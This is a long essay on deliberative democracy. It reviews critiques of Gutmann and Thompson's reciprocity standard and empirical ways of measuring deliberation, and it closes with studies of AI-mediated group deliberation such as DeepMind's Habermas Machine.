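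According to Gutmann and Thompson, a decision is legitimate if officials or citizens make it by appropriate political procedures, but how far it is morally justified depends largely on the deliberation surrounding it. The closer the discussion before the vote and the conduct after it come to the ideal of reciprocity, the stronger the justification. If two towns each chose the road by 5,600 votes to 4,400, both decisions would be binding, but the minority would have a better complaint in the town where nobody had answered them.

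Even in the better town, part of the decision will rest only on the vote count. In Oregon, item 588, the first the state would not cover, was surgery for a slipped disc. The commissioners could tell a patient why they had ranked other treatments higher, and the legislators could describe the other claims on the state's money. But if she asked why the money ran out just above her operation rather than just below it, they could say only that a majority had voted for that sum, and that she could ask the next legislature for more.

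## Objections to requiring reasons that others can accept, 1996–2026

Oregon's legislators could tell the patient with the slipped disc why other treatments came before hers. Under reciprocity, their explanation is good enough if she could accept it as a person looking for fair terms, but it is not obvious how to tell whether she could. If they ask her, she may refuse it because she is in pain. If they try to work out what she would say if she were calmer and better informed, somebody has to decide how calm and how well informed to imagine her. Critics raised this difficulty and several others soon after *Democracy and Disagreement* appeared in 1996. The political theorist Stephen Macedo collected many of their essays in *Deliberative Politics* (1999), with a reply by Gutmann and Thompson. Much of the debate among philosophers since then has been about Rawls's version of the standard.

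### Whose acceptance counts

Reidy (2007), in *Reciprocity and Reasonable Disagreement*, argued that Rawls's principle of legitimacy is "either wildly utopian or simply toothless", depending on how one reads the ideal of reciprocity behind it. In 2009, James Bohman and Henry Richardson made a similar complaint about all tests based on "reasons that all can accept", and thought deliberative democrats would do better without them.

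1. "Can accept" refers either to people as they are or to people as they would be if they were better informed and fairer.
2. Among people as they are, somebody will refuse almost any reason, so almost no law passes the test.
3. Among improved people, the result depends on the improvements, and a theorist can choose the ones that give the result she wants.
4. The standard is therefore either impossible to meet or does no work.

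In the town that chose a road over a clinic, one man may accept no reason for paying towards a road he will not use. If the town must give reasons that he would accept as he is, he has a veto. If we instead imagine him patient, well informed and as concerned for other people's time as for his own, he would accept the road. But a supporter of the clinic can imagine the people who voted for the road with the same qualities and conclude that they would accept the clinic.

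The third premise is the weak one, because much depends on which improvements the test allows. Gutmann and Thompson assume little more than that people seek fair terms, so the man who only wants to keep his money loses his veto. A woman who has no car and thinks health matters more than driving time keeps her opinion, and the council has to address it. This test can rule out racial segregation, or a law based only on private revelation. It will seldom settle the choice between the road and the clinic, and Gutmann and Thompson never expected it to.

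How far one may idealize the listener is still an open question, and *Reasonableness, Intellectual Modesty, and Reciprocity in Political Justification* (Leland and van Wietmarschen, 2012) treats it most exactly. The paper distinguishes two senses of "expect". I may expect that my neighbour won't return my ladder, because he never does, and still expect him to return it, because he should. Reciprocity uses the second sense. On this account, to think that someone should accept a claim is to think that she would accept it if she were competent enough on the subject, meaning that she knew the relevant considerations and judged them well. Citizens may have different ideas of competence. On religion, one may look for training in theology and another for long contemplation of the divine.

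Whether a citizen may use a claim in political argument then depends on two levels of competence. The first, *c*, is the level above which she believes all reasonable people would accept the claim. The second, *i*, is the highest level she may imagine her fellow citizens having when she asks what they should accept. She may use the claim if *i* is at least as high as *c*, so a theory of reciprocity that aims to keep the claim out of politics has to make sure that *c* is higher than *i*.

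Leland and van Wietmarschen use this to show why goodwill is not enough. They describe a "rationalist fundamentalist" who sincerely regards everyone as free and equal but believes that anybody with a decent grasp of religious questions would share his faith. On a scale of ten, he might put *c* at five. If *i* is six, so that he may imagine his neighbours at that level, he can conclude that they should all accept his faith and propose laws based on it without breaking the principle. A theory can prevent this by lowering *i*, so that he must assume less competence in other people, or by raising *c*, so that he must believe people disagree about religion at every level of competence.

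They prefer to raise *c*, and one of their arguments concerns science. Experts may agree on a complicated finding that the public disputes. A theory that keeps *i* low excludes both this finding and theology. The theory admits the finding but still excludes theology if citizens may imagine one another at the highest level any of them has reached and also believe that the best judges disagree about theology.

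Leland and van Wietmarschen list Gutmann and Thompson among the writers who are vague about how modest citizens must be. The criticism is fair, although Gutmann and Thompson have another way of handling the religious argument and the scientific finding. They refuse to make people adopt a believer's way of life before judging his argument, which amounts to keeping *i* low. The scientific finding is admissible under their conditions for relying on experts, so the listener need not be imagined as a scientist.

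This also helps to answer the question about the patient. Gutmann and Thompson want theorists' conclusions tested in real debate, so although the standard imagines a person with ideal motives, the evidence about her has to come from actual people. The patient's refusal does not prove that the legislators failed, but if they never asked her, they are guessing and may have missed an objection that any fair-minded person with her condition would make.

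Reidy's own remedy was for citizens to owe one another reciprocity of interests instead of reciprocity in judgment. On a natural reading, the town would owe the clinic's supporters a decision that gave their interest in health proper weight, whether or not they agreed that it did. The losers would not have to endorse the winners' reasoning, but the council would still have to give reasons. The supporters will want to know how it weighed their health against other people's time, and they must be able to assess the answer.

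### Whether argument favours the people who are good at it

If evidence about what people could accept must come from what they say, it matters who speaks and who is believed. Lynn Sanders, an American political scientist, made this her main complaint in *Against Deliberation* (1997). She argued that requiring calm, rational and general argument favours people who already talk that way, and that listeners give more credit to speakers of higher status whatever they say. She cited research showing that men talked more than women on American juries. Equal schooling or speaking time would not fully solve the problem, because part of it is how listeners judge speakers. She proposed letting people give testimony, stating their own experience in their own words, without first having to show that it bears on a common good.

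The philosopher Iris Young thought that the norms of deliberation came from institutions such as parliaments, courts and universities, and reflected how people spoke there, favoring assertive, general and unemotional speech. She wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count as political communication as well.

In *Socialist Democracy and Solidarity*, Schmitt objects that theorists of deliberation treat reasons like playing cards with their value printed on the face, so that the highest card wins. But a player can put down a tarot card, and the others will say that it is not a card at all. His example is college administrators who call for "calm and reasonable dialogue", which students of colour have learned to suspect is a polite form of domination. He thinks people cannot settle such disputes by reasoning, because they disagree about what reasoning is.

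Gutmann and Thompson can concede most of what Sanders and Young want, because reciprocity applies to what people say, not how they say it. A mother who tells a public meeting that her son had a seizure and the nearest doctor was an hour away has given a reason that everyone there can understand and assess. She needn't turn it into a general principle. Gutmann and Thompson also accept that passion sometimes achieves what argument can't. Their example is Carol Moseley Braun, the only black member of the United States Senate in 1993. That year the Senate sided, by 52 votes to 48, with supporters of renewing a patent on an emblem that included the Confederate flag. After she made an angry speech and threatened to go on speaking indefinitely, the Senate reversed itself by 75 to 25.

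They also reply that disadvantaged groups have usually found capable speakers among their own members, and have lost mostly because they lacked votes and money. This is plausible for large movements but less reassuring in the case of Oregon's Medicaid patients, few of whom spoke for themselves.

Sanders's alternative, testimony, also needs the appeal to shared reasons that she distrusts. If the mother testifies, and then a landowner testifies just as sincerely that his savings are in land that will be worthless without the road, the council must choose between them. It can count supporters, follow whichever speaker moved it more, or ask which consideration people on both sides could recognise as weightier. Only the last method gives a poor or awkward speaker grounds for complaint when she loses.

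Schmitt's point about the tarot card still holds after this reply, but it is a weaker objection than he thinks. He assumes that deliberation has to end in consensus, whereas Gutmann and Thompson expect it to end in a vote. Standards for reasons also sometimes change in response to argument. Schmitt mentions professors who excuse their attempts to seduce students by saying that "it was all in good fun". Many institutions once accepted that excuse and no longer do, after women spent years explaining why it was no excuse. Women also brought lawsuits, so it is hard to say how much the explanations contributed. The remaining question is whether groups that admit stories and emotion actually listen to the people who offer them. Under the principle of reciprocity, a group that doesn't listen is acting wrongly, but the principle provides no way to make it listen.

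### Whether the standard shuts out deep convictions

In *Mutual Respect as a Device of Exclusion*, his essay in Macedo's book, the literary and legal scholar Stanley Fish argued that Gutmann and Thompson offer respect only to people who have already agreed to argue as liberals do, and then describe everyone else as failing to show respect. In his view, this excludes religious believers in the name of fairness before they have spoken.

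Every standard for public argument excludes something, including the standard that the largest group of believers wins. Fish would agree, and argues that liberals should stop pretending otherwise. But if the only reason to prefer one standard to another is who benefits, excluded believers can complain that they lost but not that they were wronged. Fish's essay gives liberals good reason to admit that reciprocity is a moral position with opponents, but it does little to defend those opponents.

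Robert George, a Princeton philosopher of law and a Catholic, was willing to give public reasons but objected to Gutmann and Thompson's treatment of abortion. In his view, the case against abortion rests on the biological fact that a human embryo is a living member of the species and on the principle that all human beings have equal worth, so citizens can assess it without relying on revelation. He denied that the two sides were in a stand-off, and compared abortion with slavery, over which Americans had also disagreed sincerely. His objection challenges Gutmann and Thompson's claim that neither position on abortion can reasonably be rejected. It is not evidence that their standard silences opponents of abortion, since George was using that standard himself.

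A citizen whose conviction rests on her faith is a harder case. Leland and van Wietmarschen describe one, Sarah, who believes that God gives each human being a soul at conception and that killing a human being is therefore wrong. They ask what could persuade her to leave this belief out when she argues about the law.

If a citizen thinks all the most competent judges of a question agree with her, she may put her opponents' error down to pride, or to the convenience of believing something else. She then has no good reason to make allowances for them and should tell them to think harder. If she regards them as unlucky instead of lazy, she may hold back out of respect for people who cannot follow her reasons. That attitude is more generous but rather condescending, and it is unlikely to restrain her on a matter that she regards as killing. If she thinks some of the most competent judges disagree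 with her and still uses her belief to make law, she is disregarding objections that she herself considers sincere and informed. She can hardly do that while treating the objectors as equal partners in government. Leland and van Wietmarschen conclude that reasonable citizens must believe that some of the most competent judges disagree with them.

Many religious people will find it very demanding to offer only reasons that others can accept. Althorpe, in *Political liberalism’s skeptical problem and the burden of total experience*, sets out the charge that such restraint pushes citizens into scepticism about their own convictions. If it does, the requirement may fail by its own standard, because reasonable people dispute scepticism about the good life.

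Sarah can avoid part of this, since believing that able people disagree with you is different from doubting that you are right. She may hold that God and the angels know the truth about the soul, and even that everyone will know it one day. She only has to believe that nobody now alive has reached a level of competence at which disagreement ends. Philosophers of knowledge have not settled whether she can rationally remain certain after granting this. Leland and van Wietmarschen call their article an investigation of what political liberalism must demand, not a defence of it, and they allow that its demands may be a serious problem.

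I think there is a better solution. *Disagreement, public reason, and epistemic abstinence*, which Cambridge University Press published online in 2025, notes that a person's motives for finding the truth may differ from her moral motives for cooperating with people who disagree with her. A judge may be sure that a confession is true and still exclude it because the police obtained it by threats and she thinks a court should not convict people that way. Sarah could likewise be certain about the soul and think that nobody should use state power for reasons that the people subject to it cannot assess. This requires her to hold a view about fair government, whereas Leland and van Wietmarschen require one about her opponents' intellects. It is also closer to what Gutmann and Thompson say. It does not remove the strain, which a judge who lets a guilty man go free may also feel.

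If Sarah argues in public only from biology, she may be giving a reason that is not hers, and civic integrity requires her to argue from what she believes. Jeffrey Stout, a scholar of religion, proposed in *Democracy and Tradition* (2004) that citizens should state their religious reasons openly if they wish, then reason with each opponent from that opponent's own premises. He thinks this shows more respect than searching for premises common to everyone, because it treats people as particular individuals. This is right about good conversation, and reciprocity does not forbid it. Even Rawls came to allow religious arguments in public debate, provided their proponents offer proper political reasons in due course. Stout's proposal is less helpful when the conversation ends without agreement and only the religious reason is left to support the law. The people bound by the law can then object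 that Sarah has sincerely explained why she favours it but not why they should obey it.

Convictions can enter politics more easily as grounds for an exemption than as grounds for a law that binds others. Schmitt cites Joshua Cohen's view that believers do not choose their religious duties and cannot set them aside, and that ignoring this denies them "standing as an equal citizen". An atheist who cannot assess whether God requires Sarah to keep the Sabbath can still assess whether she sincerely believes it is her duty, and can see that a law requiring her to work that day would burden her more than him. This is an accessible reason to exempt her, but it doesn't justify a law that closes his shop on the Sabbath.

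### Whether politics is about interests and power

Unlike the earlier critics, Ian Shapiro, a political scientist at Yale, did not assume that people will listen to reasons if the rules of argument are right. *Enough of Deliberation: Politics Is about Interests and Power*, his contribution to Macedo's book, argues that powerful groups decide which options are considered and do not give up their advantages because somebody has out-argued them. Shapiro blamed the defeat of President Clinton's health reform in 1994 on the money and organisation of the interests opposed to it, rather than a shortage of discussion. He added that discussion can make conflicts worse. In the town's case, the clinic's supporters may learn through discussion how much the road will add to the value of certain councillors' land.

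Michael Walzer's essay in the same book was more sympathetic, but he listed more than a dozen political activities besides deliberation, including organising, demonstrating, bargaining, campaigning and raising money. Most of them call for loyalty and one-sidedness. A trade unionist on a picket line, for example, is not trying to see both sides, because her role requires her to take the union's side. Walzer thought deliberation had an important place among these activities, but not an independent one.

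Young applied the argument to political practice in an imagined exchange between an activist and a deliberative democrat, published in 2001. The activist won't sit down with officials whose agenda takes for granted the arrangements she is protesting against. If she agrees to discuss only how to distribute a spending cut, she has already conceded the cut itself. Oregon's community meetings had the same fault, because the budget was off the agenda.

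Shapiro's account largely describes how most laws come about, but this does not show that citizens have no duty to give acceptable reasons, any more than the frequency of lying shows that people have no duty to be honest. Gutmann and Thompson can also ask what is wrong with insurers defeating a health reform. If politics is only interests and power, the insurers won because they had the larger interest or the greater power. Shapiro plainly thinks the result was also unfair, and to say why, he has to appeal to something the insurers would have to recognise if they cared about fair terms.

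This reply defends the standard, but the critics also argued that a weak group is likely to lose if it limits itself to good arguments while its opponents do as they please. Gutmann and Thompson already allow for this with campaign donations, and their theory can also make room for strikes and sit-ins. Martin Luther King Jr. wrote from the Birmingham jail in 1963 that direct action aimed to create enough tension to force a community that had refused to negotiate to face the issue. He used pressure to obtain an exchange of reasons, and in the same letter he gave his own reasons at length.

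King's case is favourable because his opponents had something to lose from disorder, and many white Americans could be shamed. Schmitt complains that theorists of deliberation say little about class and about how economic power turns into political power. The complaint has some force against Gutmann and Thompson. Their principles of opportunity would narrow the inequalities that trouble him, but citizens would have to adopt those principles through a politics that the inequalities already distort. The weaker side can use reciprocity to recognise when it has a grievance, but not to work out how to win.

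### Whether citizens can know that others comply

Schmitt's remedy is solidarity, because he thinks people won't deliberate fruitfully unless they already have strong ties to one another. Some defenders of reciprocity hope that practicing it will create a similar bond. On their view, citizens who use political power only on terms that the others could reasonably accept have a civic friendship in which they govern themselves together, and the value of this relationship is their reason for complying. R. J. Leland, Andrew Lister, Blain Neufeld and Kyla Ebels-Duggan have defended versions of this idea.

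*A knowledge problem for the civic friendship view of political liberalism* (2025; in print August 2026) uses the premise that a friendship needs two sides to argue against defenders of that view.

1. In a large democracy, citizens cannot know most of the evidence that other citizens have.
2. Where this is so, they cannot normally tell whether others are complying with reciprocity.
3. If they cannot tell, civic friendship does not normally give them a strong enough reason to comply when they have moral reasons not to.
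4. So in a large democracy civic friendship does not normally outweigh those reasons.

The second step depends on how Rawls stated the duty. Citizens must *reasonably* believe that others could accept their proposals, and what a person may reasonably believe depends on her evidence. In one of the article's cases, an economist supports a policy because years of study have convinced her that even the people it hurts most could accept it. A layman would need the same years of study to find out whether she is complying with the duty.

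Another case concerns John, who belongs to a minority and has suffered discrimination. He supports a rule against it, which he thinks everyone could accept. Annette, who has had no such experience, thinks the rule costs a lot and achieves nothing. Their conversation goes badly, and John cannot tell whether she has weighed what he told her and honestly found it insufficient, or is just being stubborn. He therefore cannot know whether she has discounted him, as Sanders worried listeners would do to people like him.

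*A Knowledge Problem for the Civic Friendship View of Political Liberalism* answers several replies, including the proposal that only evidence everyone can share should count. It argues that citizens would then have to know which of their own evidence is shareable, and that this depends on facts about other people. For example, an economist may think laypeople can rely on her report of what economists agree on, without knowing that some sociologists have evidence that economists report this agreement unreliably.

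Another reply is that elections and newspapers show how citizens use their power. According to the article, they do show what people support, but not whether those people were reasonable in supporting it.

The disagreement comes from different experiences, but that is not enough for John to recognise it as reasonable. Rawls held that differences in people's whole course of life lead reasonable citizens to different conclusions, but such differences can also contribute to unreasonable disagreement. The article describes a man called Rob, who has never had trouble with the police and dismisses a woman's account of police abuse because it upsets him. Their different experiences help explain why they disagree, but Rob is still being unreasonable.

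If the duty required only sincere belief, not reasonable belief, it would be too easy to satisfy to be worth much. A man who sincerely thought that all reasonable people found concrete buildings ugly enough to outlaw could then vote to ban them with a clear conscience.

The weakest step is the third. Not knowing someone's evidence is different from having reason to think that she is breaking the rules. Even by the article's account, citizens may become fairly confident in others from their past conduct or from reliable testimony, and experts can often explain themselves in plain terms. If a citizen's reason to comply is proportional to her confidence, a relationship worth 10 to her gives her a reason of strength 7 at 70 per cent confidence and 2 at 20 per cent. Whether that reason outweighs a contrary conviction depends on how much she trusts others and how strong the conviction is. The argument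 shows that civic friendship is a fragile support, especially where people already suspect one another, but not that it is normally too weak.

Other critics think civic friendship is the wrong kind of support for the standard, even where trust is high. *Can Civic Friendship Ground Public Reason?* (2023) argues that anyone who wants to justify the standard must first explain and defend an account of who counts as reasonable, and that the value of friendship cannot supply one. That seems correct, because friends may share a faith and see no need to justify themselves to outsiders, and the value of their friendship won't show whom they are wrong to leave out.

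*A Knowledge Problem for the Civic Friendship View of Political Liberalism* ends with two options for defenders of that view. They can accept that the reasons for reciprocity are often weak, and that conscientious citizens will often set it aside when it conflicts with their deeper convictions. Or they can add respect for persons as a further ground for reciprocity. Citizens owe each other respect whether or not they are sure of getting it back, and they can act on their best judgement of what others could accept, however uncertain that judgement is.

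Gutmann and Thompson already take this second approach. They base the duty to justify on mutual respect, and a majority that outvotes a rude and unreasonable minority still owes it reasons, even though "mutual" suggests an exchange. They do make some conduct depend on what others do, as with the campaign donations, but a candidate can find out whether her opponent is taking donations without inspecting his evidence.

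Gutmann and Thompson also test something more public than Rawls does. A layman can check whether the economist has explained the basis of her conclusion and whether there is some independent ground for trusting her, but not whether her belief is reasonable, which depends on training he lacks. If her evidence is so technical that she can neither explain it to him nor offer such a ground, then on their account she has not yet given him an acceptable reason, and he can say so without knowing what she knows. John is in a similar position. He cannot know what Annette is thinking, but he can ask her why his experience doesn't change her view of the rule. If she says that his case was exceptional, he can bring other cases. If she says nothing, he knows that she has not answered him.

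## Measuring whether people deliberate reciprocally, 2003–2026

Reciprocity is the duty to give reasons that others who seek fair terms can accept. An observer can record parts of it by counting how often people give reasons and how often they reply to one another's. If John asks Annette why his experience of discrimination doesn't change her view and she says nothing, anyone reading a transcript can see that she hasn't answered him. Whether a reason is acceptable is harder to record, because that depends on what a fair-minded listener would make of it.

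### Scoring speeches

Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, proposed the Discourse Quality Index, which scores debates from their transcripts. They based it on Habermas's rules for good argument and drew partly on Gutmann and Thompson for its treatment of respect. Coders pick out every speech that makes a demand, meaning a proposal about what the meeting should or should not decide, and judge each speech under seven headings.

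Suppose the town calls a meeting to choose between the road and the clinic. A landowner says that the road would bring the hospital within twenty minutes of every house, so fewer people would die on the way, and that this would be best for the whole town. A mother says that the town should build the clinic, because the poorest families have no cars and could walk there when a child fell ill. The landowner replies that she is right about those families, and proposes running a bus along the new road so that they can reach the hospital too. The coders would probably score the speeches like this:

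| What coders score | Range | Landowner | Mother | Landowner's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to speak without disruptive interruption | 0–1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Completeness of the justification | 0–3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Appeal to a group's interest (0) or the common good (2) | 0–2 | 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for other people's demands | 0–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
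| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | not scored | 0 | 3 |
| Attempts at compromise | 0–2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The justification score measures whether people give reasons. A bare demand scores 0, a reason with no clear link to the demand scores 1, one complete argument scores 2, and two or more score 3. Helping the poorest counts as an appeal to the common good, so the mother's speech has two entries in that row. The scores for demands and counterarguments measure whether people respect and answer one another. The mother gets 0 for counterarguments because she says nothing about people dying on the way to hospital, although her argument for the clinic is as complete as the argument for the road.

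Two of the index's inventors tested it on a five-hour debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons in February 1998. They scored 56 speeches separately and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5 per cent. Some of this agreement was easy because no speaker complained of being interrupted, every speaker mentioned some group's interests, and nobody offered a compromise. Without those three measures, they agreed on 87 per cent.

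The evidence is thinnest for respect for counterarguments, the score closest to reciprocity, since both coders found a counterargument to score in only five speeches. Steenbergen and colleagues also combined the scores for justification, the common good and respect for groups into a single index for all 56 speeches. They left out respect for demands and for counterarguments, which did not apply to every speech, so the index does not show how speakers treated one another's arguments.

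A speaker can also score well on the index by responding politely without answering the objection. During the debate, a Conservative member raised a problem about the funding of men's and women's pensions. Harriet Harman, the minister, replied that the issue was important and that the pensions review was discussing it with actuaries. She received the top score of 3 for counterarguments, although she had not said whether the objection was sound. The landowner could also earn a 3 by praising the mother's point and promising that the engineers would look into it. He would lose marks only for not proposing a compromise.

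A resident who argued that God wants everyone in church, and that the road would get them there, would score 2 for justification, the same as the landowner. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that their index does not measure the substance of arguments, a fault that Gutmann and Thompson found in Habermas's approach. They also left out sincerity, because coders cannot observe it. The index can therefore show that people exchanged arguments, but not that the arguments met the moral requirement of reciprocity or that the speakers believed them. Bächtiger and Lindell also point out that researchers had not settled which scores count as high or low.

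### Comparing reasons with preferences

People may exchange arguments courteously and still end up with views unrelated to those arguments. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed measuring what participants think before and after a discussion. For their Deliberative Reason Index, each participant sorts 20 to 40 statements about an issue from strongest agreement to strongest disagreement and ranks a short list of policies.

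The researchers then compare every possible pair of participants. They calculate how closely the two people's sortings of the statements match, as a correlation between −1 and 1, and do the same for their rankings of the policies. If the first correlation is *c* and the second is *p*, the pair's inconsistency is the distance of the point (*c*, *p*) from the line on which the two are equal:

*d* = |*c* − *p*| / √2

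Two people have a distance of 0 if they agree to the same degree about the considerations and the policies (for example, *c* and *p* are both 0.6), or disagree to the same degree about both (*c* and *p* are both −0.4). But if *c* is 0.8 and *p* is −0.2, the distance is about 0.71, because they see the issue alike but want different things done about it. The index combines these distances into a group score, which is higher when the distances are smaller. It measures whether disagreements about policy match disagreements about reasons, so a group can score well without agreeing on anything.

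One of the 19 forums Niemeyer and colleagues studied was a citizens' jury of twelve people in Far North Queensland, Australia, which considered the future of a rough track through the Daintree rainforest. Jurors sorted statements, including one about erosion damaging the coral reefs, and ranked five options ranging from a bitumen road to closing the track. At the start they agreed more about the considerations than about what to do, and the group scored −0.07, about what chance would produce. Niemeyer and colleagues blame misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. By the end the score had risen to 0.49. Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums.

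This measure comes closer than the Discourse Quality Index to showing that reasons make a difference, but it does not show whether the reasons are good. If everyone in a town believed that a minority was inferior and ranked policies accordingly, the town could score very well. Niemeyer and colleagues deliberately avoid judging the substance of a group's views. They expect a diverse group with balanced information to take all the relevant considerations into account, but that depends on how the forum is set up, which the score does not measure.

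The measure could also score a reasonable disagreement as bad reasoning. The landowner and the mother might agree almost entirely about the considerations, so that *c* is 0.9, and differ slightly over whether saving time matters more than having a doctor nearby. With only two options, that small difference would lead them to rank the options in opposite orders, and *p* would be −1. Their distance would be 1.34, close to the maximum of 1.41, although neither has made a mistake. A longer list of options makes this less likely, but the town may have only two options.

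### Discussion that changes opinions

A change in opinion during a forum might come from the discussion, from the information that organisers handed out, or from outside events. Researchers can rule out outside events by giving the same survey to people who take no part. In a study in Uppsala, Sweden, one of those Niemeyer and colleagues include, the index rose substantially in both deliberating groups but not in a control group that only filled in the surveys. The control group had no briefings, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of discussion from that of information. Across their forums, Niemeyer and colleagues found that formal deliberation had at least as strong an effect as information.

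In Uppsala, the group that first worked out its own rules for discussion and practiced noticing how its members reasoned made the larger gain. Across the 19 forums, this kind of preparation made the biggest difference, especially on complicated issues. Without it, telling people that their conclusions would directly affect policy could make their reasoning worse. Niemeyer and colleagues suggest that people close to power start acting strategically to help the options they already prefer.

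Deliberative polls, developed by the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin, also use control groups. In these polls, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing papers, discuss the issues in moderated groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues held one with a sample of American voters over a long weekend in Texas. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that divided them most, while a control group that stayed at home changed much less. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, considers such polls valuable as surveys but says they give citizens no chance to construct proposals together.

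Discussion can also drive people apart. In 2005 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, with David Schkade and Reid Hastie, had small groups in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Each group's members all came from either Boulder, a liberal city, or Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Afterward, the Boulder groups had generally become more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in members' private answers.

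The discussion differed from Fishkin's weekend mainly in who took part. A woman in Boulder who argued for a climate treaty needed only to find reasons that other liberals accepted, so she got no practice in reciprocity with people who opposed the treaty. Neither index would necessarily reveal this problem. Her group could have scored well for justification and respect. Its Deliberative Reason Index could also have risen if its members' opinions about considerations and policies all shifted together, as Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge in discussing conformity. They point out that in their own forums, people who still disagreed also became more consistent, which conformity would not explain.

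### Whether the losers accept the result

Gutmann and Thompson predicted that people accept hard choices more readily when somebody has weighed their claims on the merits. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a way to increase it among 181 people in the United States, recruited online.

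The participants voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour and the use of race and gender in hiring. Every participant then learned that each decision had gone against her. Before learning this, some could explore a chart of other participants, arranged by an AI model's prediction of how much they would support the proposal. They could click on a person to read about her life and hear parts of a recorded interview. They had to look at three people with different views, and on average they looked at four and listened for six minutes. Separately, the researchers chose about half of all participants to give a 45-minute interview to an AI system.

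People who saw the chart understood the decisions better than those who did not (by 0.77 of a standard deviation) and trusted them more (by 0.71). They were also somewhat more willing to abide by them (by 0.34, with a wide margin of error), but their support for the policies themselves hardly changed. As deliberative democrats expect, then, people on the losing side can come to trust a decision without being persuaded that it was right.

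But in the researchers' model, the chart raised trust by only 0.18 among people who had given an interview, compared with 0.71 among those who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had told their own stories had invested more in the process and reacted worse to losing. These people are closest to the citizens deliberative democrats have in mind, who have given their reasons and want to know what became of those reasons. Participants could not ask one another questions or get replies, and several said in follow-up interviews that they wanted to.

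The study also shows that people can accept a decision as legitimate even when whoever made it had no right to. The researchers fixed every result beforehand and chose which profiles to show so that the apparent majority would match it. One participant suspected that the percentages were invented, but decided the process was real after hearing her own voice among the recordings. Her trust was a form of sociological legitimacy, but the vote she trusted had decided nothing. The researchers had to fix the results to put everyone on the losing side, but an official could use the same chart to make an unfair decision look fair.

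### The Habermas Machine

Forums in which people answer one another are slow and expensive. The public consultations that led to a new American formula for allocating donated kidneys took twenty years. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI system to do part of the work of such forums and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, compare it to a caucus mediator, who hears each side privately and then proposes something that everyone might accept.

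In the experiments, groups of about five people in the United Kingdom considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion, usually with reasons. One language model then drafted many group statements from these opinions. Another, trained on earlier participants' choices, predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The system counted the predicted rankings as ballots in a ranked-choice vote.

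The members then rated and ranked some of the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used their criticisms to draft new statements and held another simulated election. After another ranking, each member chose between the original winner and the revised one. In the three main rounds of testing, they preferred the revised version 64 to 68 per cent of the time.

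To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups a mediator and promised a bonus for statements that the group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, and neither side's statements went through the stage of criticism. Independent judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

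The discussions also changed opinions. The researchers measured group agreement as the size of the gap between the percentage of a group that agreed with a position and the percentage that disagreed. This gap grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides to join the majority adds 40 points, so the gain is equivalent to about one such change in every five groups. Agreement didn't rise among people who read one another's opinions without mediation. Opinions converged in a similar way where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the private mediation mattered more than the AI.

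On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority view. A computer analysis of the text suggested that the machine's first statements gave that view a weight of 29 per cent, and that the statements written after the criticisms gave it 36 per cent, more than its share of the group. Opinions nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not move.

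### Endorsing a statement without accepting the reasons

The machine searches for statements that people will endorse, but people can endorse a statement without accepting one another's reasons. The town's residents might all approve of a statement that everyone should be able to reach a doctor and that good roads matter too, but it would not settle the choice between the road and the clinic. The churchgoer and the trade unionist who both want shops to close on Sundays could endorse the same statement without either thinking the other's reason is a good one.

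Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a group statement may report several opinions, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair, as a form of "settled disagreement". If a statement sets out both sides of the abortion debate fairly and both sides endorse it, that is a good sign of mutual respect. But the statement gives neither side a reason to accept the law that the other wants.

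The machine also chooses a statement in a way that is closer to aggregation than its name suggests. Members give reasons in their opinions and criticisms, but the machine picks the winner by counting predicted preferences. A selfish ranking counts as much as one from someone who has noticed that a draft is false, as in a vote. The machine does not check facts or inform participants about the issue, a limitation that *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) also notes.

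The experiment in which people read one another's opinions and did not converge has two possible explanations. Perhaps the machine restated each person's reasons in terms the others could accept, which is what reciprocity asks of citizens. Or perhaps it removed whatever would have provoked an objection. Endorsement ratings cannot distinguish between the two, but one could test them by asking participants afterwards to state the strongest reason on the other side and say whether a fair-minded person could hold it.

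*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's 2025 objection that seeking consensus may conflict with deliberation. On his reading, Habermas never held that discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Gutmann and Thompson have a simpler reason to agree with him. They expect many disagreements to last, and a system that rewards only endorsement gives no credit for explaining clearly why people still differ.

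### What has followed since 2024

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, several of the machine's developers (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) point out that participants never deal with one another directly. This may make them more candid, since nobody has to defend an unpopular opinion in front of the group, but it may also keep them from developing the trust, empathy and reciprocity that people can build face to face. Reciprocity here means the give and take between people who meet. Gutmann and Thompson's principle is also at risk, because a participant who receives a group statement has no one to ask for a further reason.

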